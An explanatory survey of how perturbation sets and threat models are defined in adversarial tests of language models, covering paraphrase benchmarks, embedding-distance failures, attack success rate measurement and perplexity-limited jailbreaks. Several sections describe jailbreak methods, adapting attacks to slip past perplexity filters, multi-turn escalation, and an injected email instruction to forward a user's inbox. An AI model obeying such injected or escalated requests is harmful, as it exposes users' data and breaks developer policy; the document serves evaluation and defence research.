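# What counts as a perturbation in adversarial tests of language models

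## What a perturbation is when the input is text

An adversarial test changes a machine learning model's input within stated limits and checks whether the model still behaves as it should. The change is a *perturbation*, and the changed versions of an input x that the test allows form the *perturbation set* of x, S(x). Researchers developed such tests for image classifiers in the 2010s and now apply them to large language models. Some testers reword a question or add typing errors. Others alter the layout of a prompt, plant instructions in a web page that the model will read for a user, or steer a conversation over many messages toward something the model would refuse if asked in a single message. Researchers report all of these results as robustness, although the tests allow different changes and look for different failures.

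### The image case

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) defines an adversarial example for an image x with correct label y as a point x′ = x + δ, where δ has size at most ε and the classifier f mislabels the result, so f(x′) ≠ y. A norm, which is a rule for assigning a length to a list of numbers, measures the size of δ. The inputs within distance ε of x form a *norm ball*, which is S(x) in the image case. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single pixel may change by more than ε. A common limit is 8/255, or eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Zhao treats the norm and the radius ε as part of the specification, so a claim that a classifier is robust is incomplete without both.

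The norm ball limits what an attacker may change. A full *threat model* also covers what the attacker wants and knows. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one, and may have the model's internal weights or only its outputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, ask for all of this to be specified in advance. They want claims about defences to be falsifiable. Without limits on the attacker, anyone can "break" a cat detector by replacing the cat with a dog, and if the limits are vague, nobody can show that a defence has failed.

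Given S(x), a tester can ask for two quite different numbers. Let L be a loss, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let E stand for an average. Worst-case risk is the average over inputs of the largest loss anywhere in the perturbation set:

R_worst = E over (x, y) of max { L(f(x′), y) : x′ in S(x) }

Average-case risk replaces the maximum with a mean over some distribution Q on S(x), which the tester has to state:

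R_avg = E over (x, y) of E over x′ ~ Q of L(f(x′), y)

Suppose S(x) holds 1,000 versions of a single input and the model fails on one. The average-case risk is 0.001 under uniform sampling, and the worst-case risk is 1. A few hundred or a few thousand random draws are usually enough to estimate the average. Carlini and colleagues point out that such draws reveal little about the worst case. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Testers who care about the worst case therefore search for bad inputs. A search can miss the worst one, so its result is only a lower bound on the worst-case risk.

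Both formulas compare the answer on x′ with y, the label of the *original* image. This is valid only if y is still the correct label for everything in S(x). Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe this as label propagation: an image close enough to a labelled one is given the same label without a person having to check it. The norm ball therefore both limits the attacker and provides the labels the tester uses to score the answers.

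Even for images, the size of a perturbation is an imperfect guide to whether the content has changed. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, corrupted a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. After noise, motion blur or a change of colour saturation, the photograph still showed a rose hip, but the fourth corruption turned it into a picture of something else. These corruptions were thirty times the usual limit, and size is a much safer guide at small radii.

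### Looking for a distance between texts

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but there is no equivalent small change to a token. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) gives this discreteness as one reason why the image framework is hard to transfer to language models. The other reason is that a language model generates its output token by token, while a classifier returns a single label.

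Some papers still use the image formula for text. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) states the condition d(x, x′) ≤ ε and explains that the distance d often accounts for semantic similarity and preserves grammatical structure. This doesn't settle the hard part, which is how to define d. To do for text what the norm does for images, d has to be small when the correct answer stays the same and large when it changes.

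Edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, is the obvious measure of a perturbation's size, but it can be smaller for a reversal of meaning than for a paraphrase. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) includes the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which human annotators rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Turning the headline into the paraphrase takes three word edits, while inserting "not" after "may" reverses the headline's meaning in one. Any limit loose enough to allow the paraphrase also allows the reversal, and a complete rewording would need a much looser limit.

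The more sophisticated candidate is embedding distance. An embedding model turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, serves as a measure of shared meaning. Cao ran the headline, its paraphrase and its negation through nine embedding models. Eight placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored both 0.95. One of the eight, gte-base-en-v1.5, scored the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar case with a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the sentences gave 0.98.

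An audit of a working system found the same thing, which makes it less likely that these examples were just unlucky. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a software guard that raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between a rewritten instruction and the original falls below 0.60. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for trial participants who report chest tightness. It scored 0.9608 and passed. So did all 56 of the meaning-breaking edits in the audit, with scores from 0.832 to 0.9997. Fifteen faithful rewrites scored within that range, between 0.869 and 0.993, and no cutoff did much better than guessing, even when Frias tuned it on the test data. The cause seems to be how people write. In Frias's examples, the natural reversal of a sentence shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, while a faithful full rewrite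 shared about 6%.

Embeddings do contain some information about negation. When Frias held word overlap equal, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79 to 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, though the test used only ten pairs per condition and one annotator. Among the sentence pairs that people had rated most similar, Cao found the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77.25% of cases, averaged over models. That may be good enough for a rough screen, but not for ground truth, since nearly a quarter of the comparisons come out the wrong way round.

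Instead, testers mostly build S(x) from operations that should not change the answer, and then check the results. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of school mathematics problems. In 341 of them the variant has different character names, and in 336 it has numbers in another format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". The procedure discards any pair in which the change made the problem ambiguous. The paper on *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates text edits, alters only the question in multiple-choice items and keeps the answer options and the correct answer the same. It then uses a separate language model to judge whether the old and new questions mean the same. This judgment replaces the distance measure used for images, and if the judge wrongly approves an edit, the answer key is wrong for that item.

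### What the attacker may change

If no distance defines S(x), something else must limit the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues raised this point about images in July 2018, before it became unavoidable for text. They sorted attacks into five *action spaces* by what the attacker can submit. Their examples come from video, audio, email and malware, but the text families fit the scheme reasonably well.

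| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Text tests that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that no person can tell | None that they found compelling | Invisible differences in spacing, at most |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter | Paraphrase, typing errors, prompt format |
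| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Innocent-sounding audio that gives orders to a voice assistant | Attacks that must read as natural text |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam, malware | Injected instructions |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Escalation over several turns, most other jailbreaks |

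Tests in this scheme differ greatly in whether the attacker receives a starting point. A paraphrase test starts with a benchmark question that the tester did not choose for its weakness, and S(x) consists of versions of that question. Prompt-format tests work the same way, since they visibly change the layout but keep the content.

An injection test is harder to classify. The attacker writes one passage of the model's input, and everything else, including the user's request, stays fixed. S(x) is then the set of all contexts with attacker-written text in place of that passage. The text must carry an instruction, which makes it content-constrained, and it should also look unsuspicious if a person will read the document. Limits on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, are an attempt to quantify how suspicious the text looks.

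The notation fits escalation least well. Here x is a request that the model refuses, and x′ is an entire conversation with the same aim. The attacker can write each message after reading the model's last reply, so the members of S(x) are closer to strategies than to texts.

Gilmer and colleagues drew up the scheme to criticise research on defences. Well over fifty papers had assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only within a small norm ball, and many presented this as a matter of security. The review found no real product or service whose attackers would need to work that way. The most popular motivating example was a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defence for recognising handwritten digits, which had survived every attack within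 its norm ball. When they let an attacker change background pixels freely while keeping the digit legible, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing randomly placed lines across the image caused an error after a median of six attempts.

Carlini and colleagues replied the following February. (Ian Goodfellow, who helped establish the norm-ball threat model, is an author of both papers.) They accept that this threat model is "highly limited" and that passing it does not show robustness to realistic attacks. But they argue that it is precise enough to compute with, at least in principle, and that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. They therefore consider working on it "a useful exercise" and robustness under it a minimum for any serious defence.

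The reply is right if the smaller set of perturbations lies inside the larger one and both tests count the same event as a failure. If a realistic attacker can do everything the norm-ball attacker can do and more, the maximum over the larger set is then at least as large as the maximum over the ball. Both conditions can hold within one family of text perturbations. For example, a model that gives wrong answers after single typing errors will not do better against someone who may make up to five. Between families, the second condition usually fails. A model fails a paraphrase test by giving a wrong answer to a science question, which implies nothing in particular about whether it will obey a sentence hidden in an email.

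Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think that research on language models has moved too far from the well-defined problems of earlier work. Attacks can now use any input, which is realistic but leaves no common basis for comparing them. The researchers accept such work where it demonstrates a real danger, but for scientific progress they want well-defined sub-problems again. They mention jailbreaks confined to a fixed-length prefix as one possibility.

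### What has to stay the same

Image researchers needed a ball and jailbreak researchers do not because, according to Rando and colleagues, their tests protect different properties. The right output for an image classifier depends on the input, so a change large enough to turn the cat into a dog ruins the test. A rule such as "never explain how to build a bomb" holds for every input, so no change to the input can make a violation correct. How large S(x) may be therefore depends on the *protected property*, meaning whatever must stay true under perturbation.

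Paraphrase and format tests need perturbations that leave the correct answer unchanged, so their perturbation sets have to be narrow. *Fragile Reasoning* counts a "flip" whenever a model answers the original question correctly and the variant wrongly. Counting flips matters because average accuracy can hide them. In the *perturber* tests, an edit that swaps easily confused words changed about fifty answers on each model but left overall accuracy almost the same, because some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

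Injection tests check whether text from another source can override the user's authority over the model. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's email, and one message contains an order to forward the inbox to a stranger. The model should summarise that message without following the order. Forwarding the inbox might have been proper if the user had asked for it, so a judge has to know where the instruction came from to tell whether the model failed.

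In an escalation test, the protected property is compliance with a policy in every turn, so a single violation is a failure. The natural loss is therefore the maximum loss over the turns of the conversation, whereas a paraphrase test needs only the loss on one answer.

The terms *jailbreak* and *prompt injection* follow the same division, although people often use them loosely. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user through material that the model reads while working for that user. Escalation is a form of jailbreak when a user carries it out, but Rando and colleagues note that injections can also proceed gradually over several turns. A model might resist one kind of attack but not the other. For example, it might refuse to discuss explosives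 but follow an injected instruction to forward the user's inbox.

All of these tests reward a model for keeping its answer when the input changes, even though some changes make a different answer correct. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this error in image classifiers. They made small changes that altered an image's true class, according to human labellers, but not the classifier's answer. Some of the classifiers had been mathematically proven robust to changes of that size, which guaranteed that they would make the error. Defences against the usual kind of adversarial example made classifiers more vulnerable to these changes.

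If a test rewards only unchanged answers, a failure can look like stability. Suppose a paraphrase set mistakenly includes an edit that changes "withhold" to "administer". A model that recommends the same action for both versions will look stable, as will a program that always answers "B". *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) therefore tests whether a model gives the same answer when a rewording preserves the meaning of a mathematics problem, and whether it refuses or gives a warning when a change makes the problem unanswerable. Jailbreak tests similarly need to check that a model still answers harmless requests, because a model that refuses every request will pass all of them and nobody would want to use it.

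### Attack success rate

Tests of injections and jailbreaks mostly report an *attack success rate* (ASR). In jailbreak studies, this is usually the share of attack *goals* that the attacker achieves, rather than the share of attempts that succeed, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). A goal is a harmful request, such as one for help setting up a phishing website. The difference matters when the attacker gets several tries at each goal. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 0.98 for p = 0.01 and K = 392.

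The value 392 comes from a published study that reported an ASR of 0.89 for a method that sampled 392 responses per request under varied settings, against 0.31 for an older method that sampled one. Chouldechova and colleagues object that the two numbers measure different things. An ASR based on one try per goal behaves like an average-case risk, but counting the best of K tries brings it closer to the worst case as K grows. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests with no attack technique and sampled 50 responses to each at a highly random setting, which gave an ASR of 0.83. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 0.88 with about as many tries, though with a somewhat different judge.

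That judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success, is another source of trouble. Let α be the true success rate. If the judge correctly flags a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the real failures, the expected result is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Both shares can vary from one model to the next, for instance because the judge tends to misread one model's style of harmless reply. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60.

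## Limiting attacks by how natural the text looks

The success rate of a jailbreak also depends on what the attacker can write. Some methods append a string of near-random characters to a harmful request, while others rewrite the request in fluent English, and their success rates are hard to compare unless both follow the same limit. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) proposed such a limit in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. It requires every short stretch of the prompt to be reasonably likely as ordinary text. This is the closest text analogue of the norm ball, because it is a single number that anyone can compute without using the model under test. Unlike a norm ball, it is not centred on an original input, so S(x) contains every sufficiently ordinary text that pursues the harmful request x, however far its wording is from x.

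### From word counts to a threshold

Perplexity depends on the language model that supplies the probabilities. Boreiko and colleagues use a very simple one, a table of how often one token directly follows another (a *bigram* model). They counted pairs in a trillion tokens from Dolma, a public collection of web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers and computer code. If C(a) is the number of times token a occurs and C(a, b) the number of times b comes straight after it, the probability of b after a is

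P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a)

A pair that never occurs would have probability zero and make the perplexity infinite, so they add one to the count of every pair. If the first token occurs about a billion times, an unseen pair then has a probability of about one in a billion.

For a window of eight tokens, w₁ to w₈, the perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities of its seven pairs:

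PPL = [1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇)]^(1/7)

A jailbreak counts only if every window scores below 38,276 as the window slides along the prompt. Boreiko and colleagues set this threshold so that 99.9% of ten million windows of ordinary text pass. About the same share of whole prompts in a separate collection of instructions written for language models also passed.

Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary pairs have a probability of 1 in 100 and unseen pairs 1 in a billion. If k of the seven pairs in a window are unseen, the inverse probabilities multiply to 10^(2(7 − k)) × 10^(9k) = 10^(14 + 7k), and the window's score is the seventh root of that, 10^(2 + k). A window with no unseen pairs scores 100. Two unseen pairs raise the score to 10,000, which passes, and three raise it to 100,000, which fails. The limit therefore restricts how densely unseen pairs can occur but sets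 no fixed cap on their total. With these figures, a prompt of a thousand tokens could contain more than 280 unseen pairs, provided no window held more than two.

The window length and the use of pairs were both chosen through tests. When set to pass 99.9% of ordinary text, the filter rejected all 95 machine-optimised attack strings in the tuning set with windows of eight or sixteen tokens. Counting sequences of three or more tokens instead of pairs made the filter worse, because many normal sequences of that length never occur even in a very large corpus.

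The more common approach is to compute perplexity with the model under attack, so the limit differs between models. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) sets its limits so that 90% of 5,000 real user requests pass. The resulting limits range from 245 for Mistral-7B to 536 for Qwen2.5-7B, so a prompt could be allowed as an attack on one model but not on another.

### Attacks that stay within the limit

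Boreiko and colleagues tested five attack methods on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests from the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench. PRS searches randomly for a string to add to the request, and GCG uses the model's gradients to choose one. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request. AutoDAN and BEAST also aim for readable text. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which a method obtained a harmful answer, averaged over the ten models. "Adapted" means that the researchers changed the method to keep only candidate texts that pass the filter.

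| Attack | Original, no limit | Original, limit applied | Adapted, limit applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS (random search) | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| GCG | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

(For GCG with the limit applied, the paper prints an average of 0.09. That is the sum of the ten models' rates; their mean is 0.009.)

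Adapting PRS to the filter restored most of its success, and it remained far ahead of the methods designed to produce readable text. Testing only the original attacks would have wrongly suggested that the filter stopped PRS completely. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B account for about three quarters of the remaining drop in PRS's average success rate, while on Llama 3.1 8B the rate fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

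A tighter limit reduces attack success further. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold until it rejected 5% of ordinary text, PRS could hardly exceed an attack success rate of 0.25 on Llama 2 7B, measured on the first 50 requests. They acknowledge that rejecting this much ordinary text might be unacceptable in practice.

The adapted PRS strings still do not read naturally. On Llama 2 7B, their median bigram perplexity fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the threshold, but a printed example consists of mostly ordinary words that do not form sentences. Llama 2 7B's own perplexity for these strings was 56,338, and the researchers' threshold for a filter using that measure was 5,000, so strings tuned to the word-pair table would probably fail a model-based filter. When the researchers tuned PRS to the model-based filter instead, it reached the same ASR on those 50 requests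 as it had against the word-pair filter, 0.62 (compared with 0.90 without a filter), but needed about four and a half times as much computation.

The absolute rates are somewhat uncertain because the judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, makes errors. On 2,000 responses that two of the researchers labelled by hand, it missed 18% of the real successes and wrongly counted 4% of the failures as successes. If those error rates applied to every attack, the highest possible measured ASR would be 0.82, for an attack that always worked. PRS averaged 0.89 without the limit, so the judge must have missed a smaller share of its successes than the pooled 18%.

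The tested models are also from an earlier generation. They are Vicuna, Starling, Llama 2 to Llama 3.2, and the first two generations of Gemma, and none has more than about 13 billion parameters. Attack success rates on these models are a poor guide to current systems. The comparison between original and adapted attacks is more likely to carry over, because it concerns how the tester treats a filter.

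### Fluent attacks and newer models

A limit on perplexity constrains a text's fluency but not its meaning. A request written in good English falls well within the limit even if the user lies about why they want the information. So does the reversed study-drug instruction from Frias's audit, because its wording is as ordinary as the original's.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested the first kind of case on six newer open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Phi-4. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, that used role-play, hypothetical scenarios and similar methods. Their filter computed perplexity over windows of ten tokens, without Boreiko and colleagues' word-pair table. They scored each of the 600 pairs of model and prompt at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of these, including 346 successful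 jailbreaks, although a companion rule based on token ratios filtered another 803. The 346 successes are not all separate attacks, because the same pair can be counted at more than one threshold. The prompts had perplexity no higher than harmless text, so any threshold that caught them would also have rejected most normal requests.

These prompts needed no changes to get past the filter, but most of the models refused them anyway. Without any defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, and nearly all the successes came from Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. The model's own training therefore affected whether fluent jailbreaks worked, but the perplexity limit did not.

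Boreiko and colleagues also restrict the attacker to a single message. The attacker may not write the beginning of the model's reply or remove the developer's standing instructions. This threat model excludes conversations that escalate over several turns, even if every message would pass the filter. In Pratap and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 32B refused all 100 single prompts but complied in 75.7% of conversations that spread the request over four turns.

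Requiring more natural text can also change which of two models looks riskier, and by how much. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that make a model produce a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The harm is wasted computation, so the prompts need no harmful content. An earlier method drew prompts from a distribution that mostly yields strings of rare characters from several writing systems. Al-Lawati and colleagues instead drew them from a text generator that produces roughly English requests, and estimated how often each kind of prompt causes a response that long.

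| Model | Character strings | Near-English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.31% | 0.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% | 0.37% |

On the character strings, GPT-5.4 appears about 40 times as likely to fail as Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the near-English prompts, their failure rates are within a factor of 1.6 of each other. These are average-case risks, and changing the distribution Q removed most of the gap. The near-English prompts only approximate what users write. A filter that rejected 1% of real user prompts flagged all the character strings that had caused long responses, but also 68% of the near-English ones.

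Perplexity is an unreliable measure of fluency. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares several generated texts. A text made of repetitions has one of the lowest perplexities, and a short, well-formed text in which the word "carrot" modifies "sound" has the highest. A limit on perplexity would therefore allow dull repetition and penalise an unusual but grammatical phrase.

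The word-pair table also depends on the language. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests and ran the translations through the filter. It rejected 0.3% of the English originals but 29% of the German versions and 68.7% of the Finnish ones, while every Korean and Chinese version passed. The same threshold is therefore much stricter in Finnish than in English, and an attack in Finnish may fail because of the filter rather than the model. For enciphered text, *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a different measure, the average number of characters per token, because a tokenizer breaks unfamiliar strings into short pieces.

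### Neighbourhoods defined by a distance

The main alternative is to keep the original input at the centre, as the image case does. In a thesis from October 2026, Maloyan defines the neighbourhood of a text x as

B_ε(x) = {x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε}

Maloyan suggests three options for the distance d but does not tie the theory to any one of them. The first is Hamming distance, which counts substituted tokens in texts of equal length, with a suggested ε of 1 to 5. The second is Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance, with ε from 1 to 10. The third is one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings, with ε from 0.05 to 0.2.

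Embedding distance has the same problem with negation. If Maloyan's embedding model scored the edits that broke the meaning in Frias's audit as the audited guard did, all of them would be at a distance of 0.168 or less, within the largest suggested neighbourhood. The study-drug reversal would be at about 0.04, within the smallest neighbourhood.

Maloyan then measures robustness over the neighbourhood. For a system h that returns a definite answer, the measure is

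R_class(h) = E over x of [1 − max {1 if h(x′) ≠ h(x), otherwise 0 : x′ in B_ε(x)}]

This is the share of inputs x for which no text in the neighbourhood can change the system's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A second measure, R_stab, is for generated text. It fixes a reference response and compares, token by token, the probabilities the model assigns after x and after x′. The score depends on the largest average difference in the neighbourhood. Calculating it requires access to those probabilities, which Maloyan did not have for GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus.

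The central theorem concerns the first measure. Let V(h) be the probability that an attack produces a bad output. If unmodified inputs never produce one and every attack stays inside B_ε(x), then

V(h) ≤ 1 − R_class(h)

A successful attack uses a text from the neighbourhood to turn an acceptable answer into a bad one. Because this changes the answer, the input already counts against R_class. If R_class is 0.9, attacks of this kind can succeed at most 10% of the time. When a share β of unmodified inputs already gives bad outputs, the bound becomes β + 1 − R_class(h).

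R_class is hard to find because the maximum runs over every text in the neighbourhood. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about 640,000 single-token substitutions and nearly 200 billion two-token ones. Maloyan shows that, under the theorem's conditions, an ordinary attack test estimates only an upper bound on R_class, equal to one minus the measured ASR. A low ASR is therefore compatible with poor robustness if the attacks were weak.

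The theorem does not cover most of the attacks in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison. GCG adds 20 tokens to the request and PRS adds 25 plus a template, while the largest suggested edit-distance limit is 10. Raising ε to 25 would include GCG's strings, but also many texts that contain a different request and should get a different answer. Maloyan accepts that jailbreaks and prompt injections generally fall outside the neighbourhood. For these attacks, the thesis replaces the bound with a curve relating V to 1 − R_class, fitted to a validation set of attacks. Maloyan calls this relation a hypothesis. The thesis also lists the choice of an adequate distance between texts as an unsolved problem.

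## Paraphrase and typing errors on standard benchmarks

In a paraphrase test, the tester rewords benchmark questions, checks that the original answers are still correct, and scores the model again. Tests of typing errors work the same way, except that a short program makes the changes.

### Building the test

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tests two open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on original and paraphrased versions of 599 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark. One model rewords the questions and the other answers them, and then they swap roles. The rewording model must keep every number, unit and name, and it leaves the answer options unchanged. A program rejects any paraphrase that is empty, identical to the original or much shorter. If three retries fail, the test uses the original question instead.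 The other model answers both versions with randomness switched off, and the program checks its letter choices against the answer key. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points on the paraphrased versions. The largest drop was Mistral's on the easier questions, from 84% to 74%.

None of those automatic checks tests whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, and Navarro Carranza found paraphrases that had added or lost information. Suppose a model answers 90% of the original questions correctly but fails every question whose paraphrase changes the meaning. If 5% of the paraphrases do this, its score falls by 4.5 points, which would account for most of the size of the smaller drops in this test.

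Larger studies check meaning directly. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, discard any paraphrase that shares at least 80% of its words with the original. A language model then judges whether the two questions ask for the same information, and a second model checks that each implies the other. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs, they agreed that the two questions asked the same thing 92 to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The remaining few per cent could still account for part of a drop of 4 or 5 points. A stricter check with several judges left the study's conclusions unchanged.

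Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, count a change as meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to reach it. They checked the four kinds of word-level error most likely to break a question: typing errors, deleted common words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 2,400 examples and found five that failed this test, for example because an error had damaged the phrase "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. *Brittlebench* also reports an average embedding similarity of 0.962 between originals and perturbed versions, but this is weak evidence that meaning was preserved, since some of the reversed instructions in Frias's audit scored just as high.

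A judge model may approve a reworded question that can no longer be answered. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) prints a problem about the total thickness of four books. One approved version turns it into a series of questions, beginning with "How much less thick is the third book than the second book?" The model Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, and the paper counts this as a failure. The printed version is abridged and contains none of the measurements. If the full version lacks them too, Phi-4's reply was correct. This kind of rewording turned 48.9% of correct answers into failures, more than any of the other 31 kinds in the study, and no person checked the judge's approvals.

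The tester must also decide what else to hold constant. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the task, the benchmark content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. If a rewording also changes the answer format, for example, a lower score may be due to the format rather than the wording.

The number of wordings also affects the result. With about 13 rewordings per problem, Thakur and colleagues found that the answer changed between right and wrong at least once on 67.2% of problems. A single rewording would have revealed only 30% of these, and five would have revealed 74%. More wordings also lower the worst-case score, just as more tries raise an attack success rate. On a sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 solved 93.4% of problems in the original wording but only 38.2%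 in every wording. If each rewording independently made 5% of the right answers wrong, only 36% would be right under all 20 of 20 rewordings. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the number of wordings is reported with it.

### Three recent studies

In an early large study, *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions that introduce a task rather than individual questions. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks with about 6.5 million inputs. Model rankings agreed strongly across wordings on only two of the 25 tasks for which a language model had written the new instructions.

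In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They left the answer options and their order unchanged, and gave the original questions and the paraphrases to 34 models. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions of 70 to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

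Lunardi and colleagues assembled 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark, picking one of the six wordings at random for each question. On MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original than on the mixed versions, five did about as well, and one did worse. This count shows the direction of the effect but little about its size. If wording matters for a fifth of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, the middle half of a model's 1,000 scores spans only about a quarter of a point, so a model could be among the 28 after losing half a point.

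Six of the models scored between 22% and 27% on every benchmark. A model that always chose the same option would get similar scores, like the program that always answers "B", and would be perfectly consistent. This may help explain why, among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models the correlation was 0.79.

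Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, separated changes in words from changes in sentence structure. They used Llama 3.3 70B to replace words with synonyms. To change sentence structure, they used a grammar parser to find sentences that allowed a particular transformation, such as active to passive, and had the same Llama model carry it out. They tested 23 models on MMLU; on SQuAD, where the model must find an answer in a passage; and on AMEGA, where it answers open questions about clinical cases.

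| Benchmark and measure | Average drop, synonyms | Average drop, sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in % | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the correct answer (F1) in % | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on particular words than on sentence structure. The MMLU figure probably overstates this, because the synonym changes also affected the answer options. In the example they print, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". Another option, "Expectancy-value", becomes "Anticipation-benefit". The instructions told Llama to keep technical terms, but it evidently did not always follow them. On SQuAD, where the answer in the passage had to stay as it was, synonyms lowered scores by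 only 0.66 points more than changes of structure did. SQuAD is a different task, so this comparison cannot show how much of the MMLU drop comes from damaged questions.

Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when words were replaced with synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and drop. This is partly because the smallest models' scores were already too low to fall much. The smallest model scored 13.3% on the original questions, worse than guessing. Among the more capable models, size made no obvious difference. Qwen3-4B lost 9.7 points and Qwen3-235B lost 9.4.

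Brittlebench covers the widest range of changes. Romanou and colleagues first released it earlier in 2026 and revised it in October. The main tests use six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and the graduate-level science test GPQA, and four groups of perturbations:

- Word-level errors are typing errors, deleted common words, split or merged words, and extra spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
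- Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement of the question.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the words, the sentence structure or both.

The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most damaging perturbation in each group. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks, for six of the eight models.

| Model | Word-level errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
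|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
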